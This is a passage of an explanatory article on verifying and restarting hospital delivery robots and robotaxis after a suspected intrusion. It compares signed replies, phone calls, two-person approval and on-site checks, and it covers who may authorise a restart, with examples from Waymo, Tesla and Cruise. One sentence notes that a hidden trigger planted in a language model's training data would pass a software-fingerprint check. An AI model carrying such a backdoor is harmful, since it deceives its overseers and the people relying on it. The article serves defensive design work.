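so the cart should stay where it is unless it can get a more reliable answer.

### Checking the answer

The fastest protection is a signed reply, which the pharmacist signs on a separate device and the cart checks as it would a signed stop order. The signature should cover the full text of both the question and the answer. Otherwise, an intruder could ask the pharmacist whether the cart may return to the pharmacy, then attach the signed "yes" to a question about Ward A. The device also has to show the question on its own screen, because a compromised computer could show the pharmacist one question and send another to be signed.

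Signing adds less than a second, but it proves only that somebody used the pharmacist's device. A phone call can help to establish who that was. Either the pharmacist or the ward should make the call, using a number from a printed list and not one in the message. The call must also avoid the suspect equipment. Where hospital phones use the same network as the computers, as many do, a mobile phone is a better choice. A separate line doesn't guarantee a prompt answer, though. Calls to the San Francisco hotline came in on one but still had to wait when requests from the cars surged.

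Approval by two people guards against mistakes and stolen accounts. Suppose that each of them wrongly approves 10% of bad trips and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 1% of bad trips, but they also both approve only 81% of good ones. In the example with the costly mistake, asking is then worth

0.6 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 200 ≈ 4.1

instead of −2.6. If each person is free to answer only 90% of the time, though, both are free only about 81% of the time. And two people who look at the same forged camera picture will probably make the same mistake.

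The strongest check is to send someone to the robot. A porter standing next to the cart can read the label on the drawer and see whether the cart's reported location is correct, and an intruder on the network can't change what the porter sees. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it may send support staff when it can't resolve a problem remotely. Sending someone takes the longest, and it only works if staff come, which didn't happen for some of the passengers stranded in Wuhan. Companies can also come to rely on police and firefighters for this work. San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that first responders were moving too many disabled cars.

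For a hospital, the checks might compare as follows. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Added time | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply | Under 1 second | A stolen device or a deceived pharmacist |
| Phone call | 1–3 minutes | Nobody picks up, or the phones share the suspect network |
| Second approval | 1–5 minutes | Both people see the same false data |
| Someone on site | 5–15 minutes | No porter is free |

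The cart detected the login at 14:06 and has to leave by 14:20. The pharmacist could easily run out of time by trying each check in turn. It would be better to send a porter at 14:06 and make the phone call while the porter is on the way, even if the call then makes the short walk unnecessary.

None of these checks should delay a stop. The hospital should require much stronger evidence for permission to move than for an order to stop, because an impostor who can send the cart to a ward might hurt a patient, while one who can only halt it causes a nuisance.

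### Who may set the robot moving again

A robot's first movement after stopping can be as dangerous as anything it did before. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked and hit a student, then stopped in its lane. The student walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived (NTSB). A person knew about the collision before the car moved again, unlike with the Cruise car in 2023. Waymo leaves post-collision procedures to its specialist US team.

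Moving a robot out of the way, letting it finish a job and returning it to service require different knowledge, so different people can authorise them:

| Permission | Who could give it in the hospital | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Roll aside slowly | Anyone on site with the cart's key | Nobody is in the way |
| Resume after conflicting orders | The pharmacist | Which ward needs the drawer first |
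| Return to service after a suspected intrusion | A technician and a second person | Whether the software, credentials and server are safe |

The pharmacist can settle an ordinary command conflict alone, but knowing which patient needs the medicine doesn't help them judge whether someone has altered the cart's software. The technician can judge that but doesn't know which patient needs the medicine. A second person should confirm the return to service because the stolen account may be the technician's, or the technician may have caused the login and be too quick to explain it away.

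### Checks before a restart

After a suspected intrusion, the technician should keep the cart off the network and work through these checks:

1. Find the cause. If the login came from an update, the work order should show who made it and when. If the technician can't find the cause, they should treat the intrusion as real.
2. Check the software. A separate chip computes a fingerprint of each program and settings file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compares it with a list signed by the maker. The main computer can't do this reliably because altered software could report the correct fingerprints.
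3. Replace the credentials. An intruder may have copied the cart's keys and passwords, and could use them to get back into a perfectly clean cart.
4. Secure the server before reconnecting the cart, or the server may compromise it again.
5. Clear the queue. Staff should re-enter any orders they still want, since a forged one may be waiting.
6. Check that nobody is in reach, then test the brakes and the emergency button at low speed.

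A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is the one the maker approved. If an attacker planted a hidden trigger in a language model's training data before the maker signed the model, the compromised model will pass the check. The check also doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in.

At 45 minutes a cart, two technicians would need more than 11 hours to do all this for 30 carts. If the separate chip can check a cart's software in three minutes, they could screen all 30 in 45 minutes and begin with the carts that fail. The carts that pass would still need new credentials and a safe server.

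### Why a robot should not clear its own alarm

A robot can safely end some halts by itself. For example, a cart that stopped because someone walked in front of it can move on once its sensors detect a clear path, because the reason for stopping has gone. But a robot can misjudge when that reason has ended, as Waymo's cars did when they set off before a school bus had turned off its lights.

A suspected intrusion has no such visible end. The intruder may restore a missing heartbeat, and if the robot resumes after ten quiet minutes, they can restart it by staying quiet that long. The self-checks that the European vehicle rules accept aren't enough either, since the intruder may control them.

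Remote restarts need care for the same reason. Tesla's operators can reboot a car's systems remotely, and its letter says the company verifies the systems' health before the car accepts commands. A remote reboot is convenient after an ordinary software crash, but it doesn't establish that the software is genuine, and someone who had stolen an operator's access might use it to get a halted car running again.

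### A robot that nobody can restart

If the rules for restarting are too strict, the robot becomes an obstacle. The only technician who can clear the alarm may be asleep or on holiday, or the procedure may need a server that is down. A robot that needs its maker's approval for every restart might never move again if the maker goes out of business.

Robotaxi companies have built limited ways round this. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car from the lane next to the shoulder onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's operators can drive a car slowly, which the company says saves time waiting for someone to fetch it. Both methods can clear a lane without returning the car to service, but both are also potential targets for an intruder.

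For a hospital cart, a brake release that needs a physical key is simpler, and a remote intruder cannot operate it. The hospital should also have at least two people on every shift who can authorise a return to service. It should keep a sealed emergency code that works without the server and leaves a record when used.

If nobody has explained the login by 14:20, the porter can unlock the drawer with a key and carry the medicine to whichever ward the pharmacist names, while the cart stays by the wall for the technician.
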